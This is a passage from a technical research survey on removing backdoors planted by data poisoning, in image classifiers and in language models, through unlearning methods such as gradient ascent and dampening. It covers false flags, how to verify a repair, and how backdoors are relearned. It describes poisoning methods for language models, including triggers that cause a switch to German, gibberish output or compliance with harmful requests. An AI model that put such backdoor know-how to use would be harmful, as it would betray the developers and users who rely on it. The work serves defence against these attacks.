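
number of rules × (1 − ε)ⁿ

With 50 flagged images, this is below 5% for ε = 0.36, so any surviving rule almost certainly finds at least 64% of the poison. With 209 flagged images, this minimum share rises to 90%. The true figures would be better, because three given pixels are rarely all white in ordinary photographs.

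A faint pattern over the whole image is much harder to find. If it can raise, lower or leave alone each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible patterns. By the same calculation, a 90% guarantee would take about 32,000 flagged images, but the attacker has poisoned only 500. The search might still succeed, because a developer might guess from the flagged images what sort of pattern to look for. But the calculation fits Goel and colleagues' warning about the worst case, which they base on results from learning theory.

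The progressive sorting method of Chen, Wu and Zhou found nearly all the poison in some tests and none in others.

A repaired network could also help find the remaining poison. In the corrective unlearning benchmark, the dampened network correctly classified the poisoned training images as well as new ones, and Goel and colleagues suggest using such predictions to correct false labels. A developer could also flag every training image whose label differs from the repaired network's prediction. This would also flag clean images that the network misclassifies because of dampening, but removing those does little harm to retraining. If the newly flagged images include nearly all the poison, the developer could then retrain on the rest.

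## Clean samples flagged by mistake and unrepresentative flags

Flagging clean images by mistake does little harm when a developer only discards the flagged images and retrains. But gradient ascent and dampening make the network unlearn what it learned from the flagged images, so a clean image among them makes it unlearn something correct. These methods can also fail when every flagged image is poisoned, if the flagged images differ from the poisoned ones the developer missed.

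### False flags in gradient ascent

Gradient ascent on a patched dog image labelled "airplane" lowers the probability of a false label, but on a clean frog image flagged by mistake, it lowers the probability of the correct label, "frog", and so weakens whatever the network uses to recognise frogs.

The loss used in anti-backdoor learning shows how much precision matters. The ascent term is an average over the flagged set, so at a precision of 50%, half of it pushes against the backdoor and half against ordinary classification. Meanwhile, the missed poison reinforces the backdoor through the other term. If the network has learned all the poisoned images about equally well, the result is

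net push against the backdoor = (precision − poisoning rate) ÷ (1 − isolation rate)

With 10% of the data poisoned and 1% flagged, the net push is 0.91 at 100% precision, 0.40 at 50% precision and zero at 10% precision. Random flagging would have a precision of 10%, so ascent weakens the backdoor only if the flags are more precise than random flagging. If the program applies ascent to the flagged images alone, nothing counteracts it and the net push equals the precision.

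Ascent may also damage clean classification before it weakens the backdoor, because it starts slowly on images that the network has learned well. If the network gives the label of a poisoned image a probability of 0.999 and that of a wrongly flagged clean image 0.9, the clean image at first contributes as much to the update as 100 such poisoned images. A developer who stops as soon as clean accuracy drops could therefore stop too early to weaken the backdoor.

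Further training on clean images can repair much of this damage, as it did for D-BR in the clean-label tests, where at least 80% of the flags were false. But the images used for this repair must actually be clean. When Chen, Wu and Wang chose the images for D-BR using spectral signatures or a loss ranking from an earlier defence, the final attack success rate was higher than clean accuracy for BadNets, Blend and a clean-label attack. A poor ranking can make both the flagged and clean sets unreliable, and poisoned images in the clean set may restore the backdoor during relearning.

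### Flagging more of the data

Li and colleagues varied the isolation rate from 1% to 20% on CIFAR-10 with six attacks. As they flagged more images, the attack success rate fell, but so did clean accuracy. They conclude that isolation rates below 5% work reasonably well against all six attacks.

That limit depends on the poisoning rate. At their usual rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images. An isolation rate of 20% flags 10,000 images, so at least half of them are clean, and gradient ascent reverses training on at least 11% of the clean data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, at least 80% of the flagged images would be clean even with an isolation rate of 5%. A developer who doesn't know the poisoning rate is therefore safer flagging a small set.

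Some of the drop in clean accuracy may come from extra ascent steps rather than false flags. If the program goes through only the flagged images during ascent, in batches of 64, an epoch has eight steps at an isolation rate of 1% and 157 at 20%. More steps would lower both the attack success rate and clean accuracy, even if every flag were correct. Repeating the test with a fixed number of steps would separate the two effects.

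### When no image is poisoned

In a clean dataset, every flagged image is a false positive. Li and colleagues ran the complete method on three clean datasets, flagging 1% of the images each time.

| Dataset | Images flagged | Accuracy with normal training | Accuracy with anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 89.12% | 88.41% |
| GTSRB | about 390 | 97.87% | 96.41% |
| ImageNet subset | about 120 | 89.93% | 88.31% |

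The method reduced accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, less than any of the three rival defences did in the same test. The true reduction may be somewhat larger, because only the defended networks benefited from random changes to the training images.

The damage is probably small because the ranking picks the clean images with the lowest loss. Ascent starts slowly on these, and the network can recognise them from similar images in the rest of the data. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, supports the second point. A network trained on CIFAR-10 without the 1,000 lowest-loss images still classified 93.1% of them correctly, while one trained without the 1,000 highest-loss images classified only 67.3% of those correctly. A detector that wrongly flags unusual images could therefore do more harm than one that wrongly flags easy ones.

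### False flags in dampening

Dampening shrinks a weight when its importance on the flagged set is much greater than its importance on all the data. Clean images flagged by mistake change only the weight's importance on the flagged set. How much harm they do depends on whether they have something in common.

Suppose again that 1% of the data is poisoned and that a trigger weight has an importance of 1 on poisoned images and 0.001 on clean ones. An ordinary weight helps the network recognise white airplanes, which make up 2% of the data. Its importance is 1 on those images and 0.01 on all others. The table gives the importance ratios of the two weights.

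| Flagging precision | Trigger weight | Ordinary weight, false flags random | Ordinary weight, false flags all white airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 46 | 0.7 | 17 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 30 |

With a threshold of 10 and perfect flags, the method selects only the trigger weight. At 50% precision, random false flags don't change the selection, but if all the false flags are white airplanes, the method also shrinks the ordinary weight to a seventeenth of its value. At 10% precision, the method fails to select the trigger weight in both cases. If the false flags are white airplanes, it damages the network and leaves the backdoor in place.

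For a weight that only the trigger uses, the ratio is simply

importance ratio = precision ÷ poisoning rate

A threshold of 10 therefore requires a precision of more than ten times the poisoning rate, so above 2% if the attacker has poisoned 0.2% of the data and above 10% if the attacker has poisoned 1%. If the program averages the gradients in each batch before squaring them, the ratios are much higher at perfect precision but fall roughly with the square of the precision. With batches of 512 and a poisoning rate of 1%, the limit drops from about 8,400 at perfect precision to about 85 at 10% precision.

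The example is optimistic in assuming that poisoned and clean images have equally large gradients. If the network has learned the poison much better than the ordinary task, a few hard clean images can dominate the average gradient of the flagged set.

*MUBox* applied dampening to a clean CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 clean images as the set to forget, which is equivalent to flagging with a precision of zero. The network's accuracy was 93.24% before unlearning.

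| Images to forget | Accuracy after dampening | Accuracy after SCRUB |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from all classes | 50.14% | 93.26% |
| Lowest loss | 82.01% | 93.01% |
| Highest loss | 65.40% | 93.13% |
| Random, airplanes only | 82.37% | 92.85% |

In the airplane test, the dampened network misclassified all 1,000 images. Test accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, about the drop expected from losing the whole class. This fits the ratios, since a weight used only for airplanes has a ratio of 10 when every flagged image is an airplane. The result matters for backdoors because clean samples flagged by mistake often come from the target class, as Zhao and Wressnegger found with their loss-based detector.

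It is harder to explain why random false flags did the most damage, since they should leave most ratios near 1. A few hard images may account for most of a weight's importance, in which case the ratio can reach 50 if one of them is in a flagged set of 1,000. But then the highest-loss images should have done even more damage, and they did less. *MUBox* took its settings from the original papers and describes dampening as sensitive to them, so tuning might have prevented some of the damage.

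SCRUB preserved the network's accuracy in all four tests partly because it changed the network so little. In each test, the network still correctly classified at least 99% of the images that SCRUB was supposed to make it forget.

*MUBox* also tested dampening with perfect precision. It poisoned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a 4×4 patch and gave the methods all of them. Dampening removed the backdoor and preserved clean accuracy. Together, the two tests suggest that dampening depends heavily on correct flags, although they differ in more than precision, since this one used a poisoned network and five times as many flagged images.

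### Few experiments vary precision

Researchers have measured the effect of missing poisoned samples much more often than the effect of flagging clean ones. In 2024, Goel and colleagues named false positives as a complication for future work, and later studies have mostly left the question open. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) rules out false positives by defining the flagged set as a subset of the manipulated data. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) examines flawed flagged sets, but for language models, and the flaws are incomplete, rewritten or watermarked texts.

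de Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, compared five unlearning methods on networks trained with wrong labels. They gave three of the methods between 25% and 100% of the mislabelled images and found that accuracy rose steadily with the share. They describe the unlearning of wrongly flagged clean images as untested.

Aramandla's thesis mixed clean images into the flagged set, but it lowered the precision and the identified fraction at the same time. A better-controlled experiment would keep the same 50 poisoned images in the flagged set and add 0, 50 and 450 clean ones, giving precisions of 100%, 50% and 10%. It would also need to compare random clean images with clean images that real detectors flag.

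### Flags that favour the easiest poison

Detectors find some kinds of poisoned images more easily than others, so the images they flag are not the random sample of the poison that Goel and colleagues assume. Ranking by loss finds the poisoned images that the network has learned best and misses those with a high loss. Ranking by sensitivity to rotation is more likely to flag images whose features change a lot when the image is rotated, so it tends to miss patched images that already belong to the target class.

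This bias may matter little for gradient ascent when every poisoned image has the same patch. But if the trigger varies from image to image, the flagged set may contain only the variants that are easiest to detect, and the network could keep the backdoor for the others.

Dampening can suffer even with a fixed patch. Suppose 50 of 500 poisoned images are flagged and have a probability of 0.999 for the attacker's label, while the 450 missed ones have a probability of 0.99. For a weight that only the trigger uses, the gradient is ten times larger on the missed images, and its square is 100 times larger. If the importance on the flagged images is 1, the importance on all the data is

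0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100) = 0.90

The ratio is then about 1.1, compared with 100 for a random sample, and the method would leave the weight unchanged. The numbers are invented, but the gap between 0.999 and 0.99 is small enough to be realistic. The importance measure in *Potion* should be less vulnerable, because it doesn't use the loss.

Flagged images can also be too similar. If a tip-off leads to one source that supplied only patched images of dogs, every flagged image shows a dog. Weights that help the network recognise dogs then matter much more to the flagged set than to the rest of the data, and dampening may shrink them. The white airplanes above have the same effect, but here every flag is correct.

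Some bias in which samples are flagged is useful. For example, Δ-Influence found the few images that made the Witches' Brew attack work. Goel and colleagues leave open what makes a flagged set representative enough and how large it must be. They also call for tests against attackers who know the unlearning method. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) has since shown that an attacker can plan for the deletion of certain samples.

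### Several triggers, only one of them flagged

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor. Suppose 250 images have a white patch, another 250 have a blue one, and all 500 are labeled "airplane". If the developer flags all the white-patched images and nothing else, the identified fraction is 50% and the precision is 100%. Both numbers look good, but the developer has found none of the poisoned images for the blue-patch backdoor.

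Ascent on these flags lowers the probability of "airplane" when the white patch is present. It has no direct effect on the weights that detect the blue patch, and ordinary training on the remaining data continues to reinforce them. For dampening, the ratios depend on how much the two backdoors share:

- A weight that only the white patch uses has a ratio of 200.
- A weight that both patches use has a ratio of 100.
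- A weight that only the blue patch uses has a ratio of zero.

The method could therefore weaken both backdoors if they rely on the same weights to produce the label "airplane". This is less likely when the triggers have different target classes. Neither Li and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues tested two triggers at once, so it is uncertain how much real backdoors share weights.

Flagging samples by their loss makes it more likely that the flagged samples cover only some of the triggers, because images with the trigger that the network learns first can fill the whole quota. If two triggers each appear in 2,500 images, all 500 flagged images could contain the same trigger. Li and colleagues' method also relies on each trigger being tied to one target class, which may be another reason it failed against the version of BadNets in which the trigger shifts each class to the next.

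A developer who suspects a second trigger can rank the training images again after the first repair. If ascent has worked, the white-patched images now have a high loss and drop out of the ranking, which should leave room for the blue-patched ones.

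## Checking that the backdoor is gone and stays gone

After a repair, a developer needs to check whether the network now classifies triggered images correctly and whether it will still do so after further training, because a low attack success rate does not establish either.

### Low attack success without repair

Suppose a backdoor made a network classify patched images as airplanes, and the repaired network classifies them all as frogs. The attack success rate is then 0%, and clean accuracy can be as high as before. But on a balanced ten-class test set, only the patched frogs get the right label, so corrected accuracy is 10% (11% if the tester leaves out the airplanes). An attacker can still cause errors by adding the patch, but can no longer choose which wrong label the network gives.

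Trigger shifting under gradient ascent could produce a network like this, and the main papers on the method do not report the measure that would reveal it.

| Work | Method or benchmark | What it reports for triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Anti-backdoor learning | Attack success rate |
| Chen, Wu and Wang | D-BR and D-ST | Attack success rate |
| Mozafari and colleagues | CUTS | Attack success rate |
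| Goel and colleagues | Corrective unlearning benchmark | Corrected accuracy |
| Schoepf and colleagues | Potion | Corrected accuracy relative to a network trained without the poison |
| Wu and colleagues | BackdoorBench | Both |

Some papers combine attack success with clean accuracy, which doesn't help. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, use a rating of this kind:

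rating = (1 + drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy) ÷ 2

If either rate rises, its drop counts as zero. The network that labels every patched image a frog gets the top rating of 100% if attack success falls from 100% to 0% and clean accuracy stays the same. Even a network that labels every image a frog, patched or not, gets about 60%, while an unrepaired network gets 50%.

### When rejecting the wrong label is enough

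On the two-class PCam cancer scans, the exception noted earlier, SCRUB restored corrected accuracy from few flagged images because rejecting the attacker's label leaves only one other label. Goel and colleagues found that dampening also worked there with few flagged images.

Ascent could still overcorrect. Suppose the attacker's label is "no cancer" and ascent replaces the backdoor with the rule "patch means cancer". The attack success rate would be 0%, because it is measured only on patched scans that do contain cancer, but the network would misclassify patched scans of healthy tissue. Goel and colleagues measure corrected accuracy on all patched test images, so this network would score only about 50% on a test set with equal numbers of scans in each class.

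### Testing on flagged samples held back from the repair

A developer who can't reproduce the trigger has no triggered test images except the flagged ones. Goel and colleagues had to choose each method's settings under this restriction, so they propose a score that gives equal weight to validation accuracy and to the share of flagged samples whose predicted class changes.

A bad repair can do better on this score than a good one. In the running example, about five of the 50 flagged images are real airplanes, which a correct repair leaves as they are. The table assumes a clean validation set.

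| Network | Validation accuracy | Flagged images that change class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 90.5% | 0% | 45% |
| Correctly repaired | 90.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Calls every patched image a frog | 90.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Calls every image a frog | 10% | 100% | 55% |

For dirty-label attacks, the developer can do better by labeling the flagged images by hand with their true classes. The share that the repaired network classifies correctly is an estimate of corrected accuracy. This doesn't work for clean-label attacks, because the labels are already correct and the network gives the right answer with or without the backdoor.

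The test should use flagged images that played no part in the repair, because a method may fix the images it works on and leave the backdoor active for others. A developer with 50 flagged images might repair the network with 40 and test it on the other ten. But a network that still fails on 26% of patched images has a 5% chance of getting all ten right. With 100 test images, a failure rate of 3% would have about the same chance of going unnoticed.

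Dampening is fast enough that the developer can run the repair five times and use each of the 50 flagged images once for testing. The developer divides the images into five groups and holds back a different group in each run. These runs test the procedure rather than the final network, which the developer would repair using all 50 images.

Even held-back images were part of the original training set. Goel and colleagues found that repaired networks classified poisoned training images more accurately than new images with the patch, so the test probably makes a repair look better than it is. But they also found that when a small number of cat and dog labels had been swapped, the networks classified new cats and dogs almost normally and still gave wrong answers for the mislabelled training images. The researchers therefore recommend checking training images and new images separately.

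A more serious limit is that the held-back images come from the same detector as the rest of the flagged set. If the detector found only the white patches and missed the blue ones, the network can pass the test while the blue-patch backdoor still works. Splitting the flagged set at random doesn't help, because neither part contains blue-patch images. It would be safer to test on poisoned images from a different source, such as a second detector or a misclassified input that a user reported.

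### When later training brings the backdoor back

Dampening and ascent often reduce clean accuracy, so a developer may want to fine-tune the repaired network afterwards. Lin and colleagues measured how this affects the backdoor, using CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. For the repair, they ran gradient ascent on clean images rather than flagged samples, noted which weights changed most, and set those weights to zero in the backdoored network. They then fine-tuned the network on a clean 5% of the data. The table shows attack success rates.

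| Attack | After zeroing | After ordinary fine-tuning | After modified fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% | 1.69% | 1.37% |
| Blended | 0% | 6.39% | 2.61% |
| Frequency trigger | 0% | 5.57% | 2.64% |
| Sample-specific trigger | 0% | 7.6% | 1.66% |

Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 81–83% to about 91%, but it also partly restored the backdoor. The modified version, which penalises large gradients, limited how much of the backdoor returned.

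The effect is real but small, and part of it does not come from the backdoor. A network with 91% clean accuracy and evenly spread errors would assign about 1% of the images from other classes to the target class, and the BadNets result is barely above that. By the same reasoning, the zeroed networks should have assigned about 2% to the target class, but they assigned none. Zeroing had apparently stopped them from predicting the target class on patched images, and fine-tuning would restore some ordinary errors as well as some of the backdoor.

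The size of the training steps had a much larger effect. Lin and colleagues repeated the modified fine-tuning with four step sizes.

| Step size | Attack success, average of eight attacks | Attack success, Blended | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.69% | 0.57% | 79.43% |
| 0.01 | 2.18% | 2.61% | 91.70% |
| 0.001 | 7.12% | 15.19% | 92.50% |
| 0.0001 | 15.37% | 29.33% | 91.83% |

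With the smallest steps, Blended returned to 29% even though the fine-tuning images contained no poison. Small steps keep the network close to the backdoored one, and the quickest way to regain clean accuracy may be to rebuild features that the trigger also uses. This explanation fits another observation by Lin and colleagues, that the neurons whose weights changed most during ascent on clean images also tended to change most during ascent on poisoned ones.

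*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found a similar effect when fine-tuning backdoored networks directly. With small steps, the attack success rate stayed high even after 100 epochs. With a step size of 0.1, the backdoor disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy fell. Alternating between large and small steps reduced the success rate of the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.8% to 8.1%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at 97.8%. This supports the suggestion that fine-tuning failed in some of the earlier comparisons because its steps were too small.

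### Suppressed or erased

The fine-tuning images in those experiments were clean, but a repaired network can regain much more of its backdoor if later training includes even a little poison. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) took networks that five defences had repaired and trained them briefly on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. All the repaired networks quickly relearned the backdoor. For the two defences with the best initial results, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, attack success rose again to about 82% and 85% on average. A network that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same training.

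The comparison with a clean network matters because any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned samples. The repaired networks learned it faster, so they must have kept something that made relearning easier. For example, a repaired network may still detect the patch but link it less strongly to "airplane", so that later training only has to restore the link. Such a repair suppresses the backdoor without erasing it, since a network whose backdoor had been erased would learn it no faster than a clean one.

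*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also concludes that backdoors lie dormant in repaired networks. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) defines complete unlearning as fully removing the backdoor's effects while performing comparably to a clean model on the ordinary task. A suppressed backdoor can meet that definition only if quick relearning doesn't count as one of its effects.

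One repair that did last in the tests by Min and colleagues was fine-tuning the network on real poisoned images with their correct labels. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Attack | After the repair | After brief training with some poison |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.94% | 1.08% |
| Blended | 3.37% | 4.93% |
| Sample-specific trigger | 0.53% | 2.47% |
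| Clean-label | 0.52% | 0.41% |
| Average | 1.34% | 2.22% |

Min and colleagues call this repair impractical because it assumes that the defender knows the trigger. But a developer with a flagged set has some real poisoned images and can correct their labels by hand. The experiment does not show how many relabeled images are enough, or whether the repair would last if undetected poisoned images remained in the training data.

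To find out why this repair lasted, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored one in different proportions. For the other defences, the attack success rate passed 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used correctly labelled images, the rate stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. The other defences had apparently changed the weights only enough to make the attack fail, leaving them close to weights that would make it work.

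The same paper proposes path-aware minimization, which tries to move the weights further from the backdoored network. It computes each update at a point slightly closer to that network, where the backdoor is stronger and training has more to correct. It uses reconstructed triggers instead of real ones. After brief training on data that included some poisoned samples, the average attack success rate was 4.55% on CIFAR-10, 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet.

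The five defences did not include anti-backdoor learning or dampening. Dampening seems likely to suppress the backdoor rather than erase it, because it shrinks weights without changing their sign, and further training could enlarge them again. The backdoor is most likely to return when the developer keeps using the old training data. In the CIFAR-10 tests at a 5% poisoning rate, fewer than 25 poisoned images were enough to bring it back. In the running example, 450 undetected poisoned samples remain in the data the developer would use for the next update.

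### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

A test with the original trigger can also miss a backdoor that responds to other patterns. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested four attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They found that after several defences the original trigger worked no better than chance, but other patterns still achieved attack success rates above 90%.

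One objection is that small, carefully computed changes to an image can fool clean networks too, so a successful pattern does not prove that a backdoor survived. Abad and colleagues address this by checking whether the new patterns change the network's features in the same direction as the original trigger:

backdoor direction = average features with the trigger − average features without it

They scale the result to length 1. In a backdoored network, moving an image's features in this direction greatly raises the target class's score and hardly affects the others. An ordinary search, which ignored this direction, often found patterns that moved the features the same way. That supports their explanation, although one would expect any successful pattern to move the features in a direction that raises the target class's score.

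A developer could adapt this measurement to flagged samples by using the flagged images for the average with the trigger and clean images from the same true classes for the average without it. If the difference between the two averages still strongly favours "airplane" after the repair, the backdoor has probably been suppressed rather than removed.

### Variation between networks trained alike

Two networks trained in the same way on the same data can respond differently to the same repair. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the random order in which training processes the images. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with 75 different seeds on each of two datasets, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, which groups the same images into 20 broader classes. They then ran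 each unlearning method ten times on every network to make it forget whole classes.

Dampening was among the least consistent methods. Its accuracy on the remaining classes had an average variance of 120 across training seeds, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points for bad teacher. Dampening's variance also differed greatly depending on which class was to be forgotten.

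Many studies train one network and repeat only the unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues show why this is not enough. With I trained networks and J unlearning runs on each,

variance of the average result = (training variance + unlearning variance ÷ J) ÷ I

For dampening, the variance was about 120 between networks and about 40 between unlearning runs on the same network. Averaging ten runs on one network gives a result with a variance of about 124, while averaging one run on each of ten networks reduces it to about 16. More runs on a single network can't bring the variance below about 120.

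The number of networks needed for a fair comparison therefore depends on the method. Estimating accuracy on the remaining classes with a 95% confidence interval two points wide would take 494 trained networks on average for dampening and one for bad teacher. Most researchers cannot train hundreds of networks, but they can report how much their results vary. Goel and colleagues used three seeds. With a standard deviation of 11 points, three networks would give an interval about 25 points wide. Their results may vary less, since they tuned dampening for each case and removed a backdoor rather than a class.

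Lanyon and colleagues also found a flaw in the published dampening code. It averages the gradients in each batch before squaring them, and the unusually high importance ratios in the corrective unlearning benchmark were an earlier sign of this. Because the result depends on which images share a batch, repeated runs on the same network can differ. Squaring each sample's gradient separately removed that variation and made accuracy on the remaining classes steadier between training seeds. But the standard deviation of accuracy on the forgotten class rose from about 0.3 to 21 points, which means that dampening often failed to forget the class completely. Lanyon and colleagues had kept the old threshold of 10, and the corrected importance ratios are probably lower, so fewer weights pass it. Correcting the code therefore means choosing the threshold again.

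## Language models and poisons without a fixed trigger

Researchers have tested gradient ascent and dampening mostly on classifiers, with poisoned samples that share a trigger and a false label. Both methods are harder to apply when the poisoned samples have no trigger in common or when the model generates text. An image classifier chooses from a short list of classes, while a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step.

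### What changes when the model generates text

A language model has no single target class. The attacker may want gibberish, a switch to another language or compliance with a harmful request, and many different texts would count as success. The flagged item may be a document from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. It may also be an instruction-and-answer pair from fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples. In either case the loss adds up over the tokens:

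loss on a flagged text = sum over its tokens of −log(probability of the token, given the text before it)

Gradient ascent can raise this loss with the usual update rule, but many of the tokens in a poisoned document may be harmless. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They inserted a trigger phrase into texts of 2,048 tokens and replaced the 300 tokens after it with a German translation, so only about 15% of the tokens are part of the attack. Even if such a text is correctly flagged, ascent on all of it would also make the model less likely to produce ordinary English.

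Harmless tokens may dominate the first steps of gradient ascent, because the gradient for a token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If the model gives an attacker's token a probability of 0.99 and an ordinary word 0.3, the ordinary word's gradient is 70 times larger. A developer can restrict ascent to the tokens after the trigger, or to the answer in an instruction-and-answer pair, but even a harmful answer consists largely of normal words and grammar.

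Training a model to avoid the attacker's output also leaves many other wrong outputs possible. A model that no longer begins a harmful answer with "Sure" may begin it with "Certainly". *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* warns that gradient ascent can shift a trigger's effect in this way even when the loss includes ordinary training on clean data.

A gibberish backdoor has no fixed output to unlearn. Souly and colleagues made each poisoned document from a short piece of real text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000. The model can learn that random tokens follow the trigger, but not which ones. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the particular tokens in the flagged documents, but much of that probability may go to other random tokens.

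Dampening still uses an importance ratio and a threshold when applied to a language model, but the developer has to decide whether a sample is a token or a whole document. Averaging the gradients over a document before squaring them can change the ratios, as averaging over a batch of images does. Computing the reference importances also requires training text, which someone who downloaded a finished model may not have.

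| Part of the method or test | What needs a new definition for generated text |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Which tokens of a flagged text to unlearn |
| Dampening | What counts as one sample, and which text serves as the reference |
| Potion's stopping rule | When a response no longer counts as the attacker's output |
| Attack success rate | A test for the behaviour, such as language or compliance |
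| Clean accuracy | Fluency and performance on a range of tasks |
| Corrected accuracy | What a good response to a triggered prompt is, since there are many |

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents containing gibberish, placed at random.

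Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and the rise exceeded 200 in every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

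Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a three-word trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

The formula used earlier for images also gives the share of poisoned samples a developer must find for retraining to work. In that formula, m is the largest number of missed poisoned samples at which the attack still fails. In the experiments, m was between 100 and 250, and the table uses the cautious value of 100. The table also includes an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training tokens, as some earlier research assumed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

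| Poison in the training set | Share to find, 600-million-weight model | Share to find, 13-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 60% | 60% |
| 500 documents | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 documents | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% of tokens | 98.6% of about 7,100 | 99.94% of about 155,000 |

If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, the share of them that the defender must find does not rise with model size. But the attacker can easily raise that share from 60% to 90% by planting 1,000 documents instead of 250.

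Precision gets harder to achieve as the training set grows. If clean documents are as long as poisoned ones, the smaller model's training set has about 7 million documents and the larger model's has about 155 million. A detector that finds all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would have a precision of 0.35% on the smaller set and 0.016% on the larger. Discarding 1% of the text does little harm if the developer retrains, but retraining a large model is very expensive. Ascent and dampening avoid that expense but need far more precise flags.

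The low poisoning rate could help dampening in one respect, because a weight that only the trigger uses can have an importance ratio as high as 1 divided by the poisoning rate. For 250 documents in the largest model, that limit is more than 600,000. Souly and colleagues did not test removal, so their experiments don't show whether such weights exist.

The numbers may also differ for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more poison. In their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and later fine-tuning removed the backdoors from pretraining. They note that other researchers have found backdoors in larger models that persisted after fine-tuning.

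### Removal when all the poison is known

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave each removal method the complete list of poisoned samples. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether each was positive or negative. In most tests they poisoned about 1.5% of the data, in four ways:

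- **Targeted poison.** Witches' Brew makes small, individually computed changes to correctly labelled images so that the network misclassifies one chosen test image.
- **A word backdoor.** GPT-2 learns to give the attacker's answer for reviews that contain the word "Disney".
- **Indiscriminate poison.** Altered images lower the network's accuracy on all test images.
- **Gaussian poison.** Random noise leaves accuracy almost unchanged but leaves a statistical trace in the model.

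Four of the eight methods were gradient ascent, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, SCRUB and dampening. The other four trained only on the remaining data. Two of these updated the whole network, one with added noise and one without, and two updated only the last few layers, one after resetting them and one without resetting them. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training.

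None of the methods matched retraining in every case, but their results varied widely. The table shows test accuracy after ten epochs for the strongest indiscriminate attack, with 1,250 poisoned images.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 69.62% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 84.15% |
| Further training of the last layers | 63.80% |
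| Last layers reset and retrained | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent, alone or with ordinary training | 10% |

Further training recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy. SCRUB recovered about 74%, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it completely failed against this kind of poison. Gradient ascent reduced the network to random guessing.

Further training preserved accuracy but barely weakened the targeted poisoning attack. Gradient ascent weakened it somewhat but lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

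On GPT-2, none of the six methods tested removed the "Disney" backdoor. Ascent did not improve results as it had on images. Resetting the last layers also failed, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that it badly damages the model's ability to generate text. Resetting had reduced the Gaussian trace in a GPT-2 that used a classifier instead of generating its answer. This comparison is only weak evidence that generation makes removal harder, because the poison differed too.

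The Gaussian test needs a different reading. For each poisoned image, Pawelczyk and colleagues compute how the loss changes with the pixels of the clean original and compare that gradient g with the noise ξ added in training:

trace = (g · ξ) ÷ (size of g × standard deviation of the noise)

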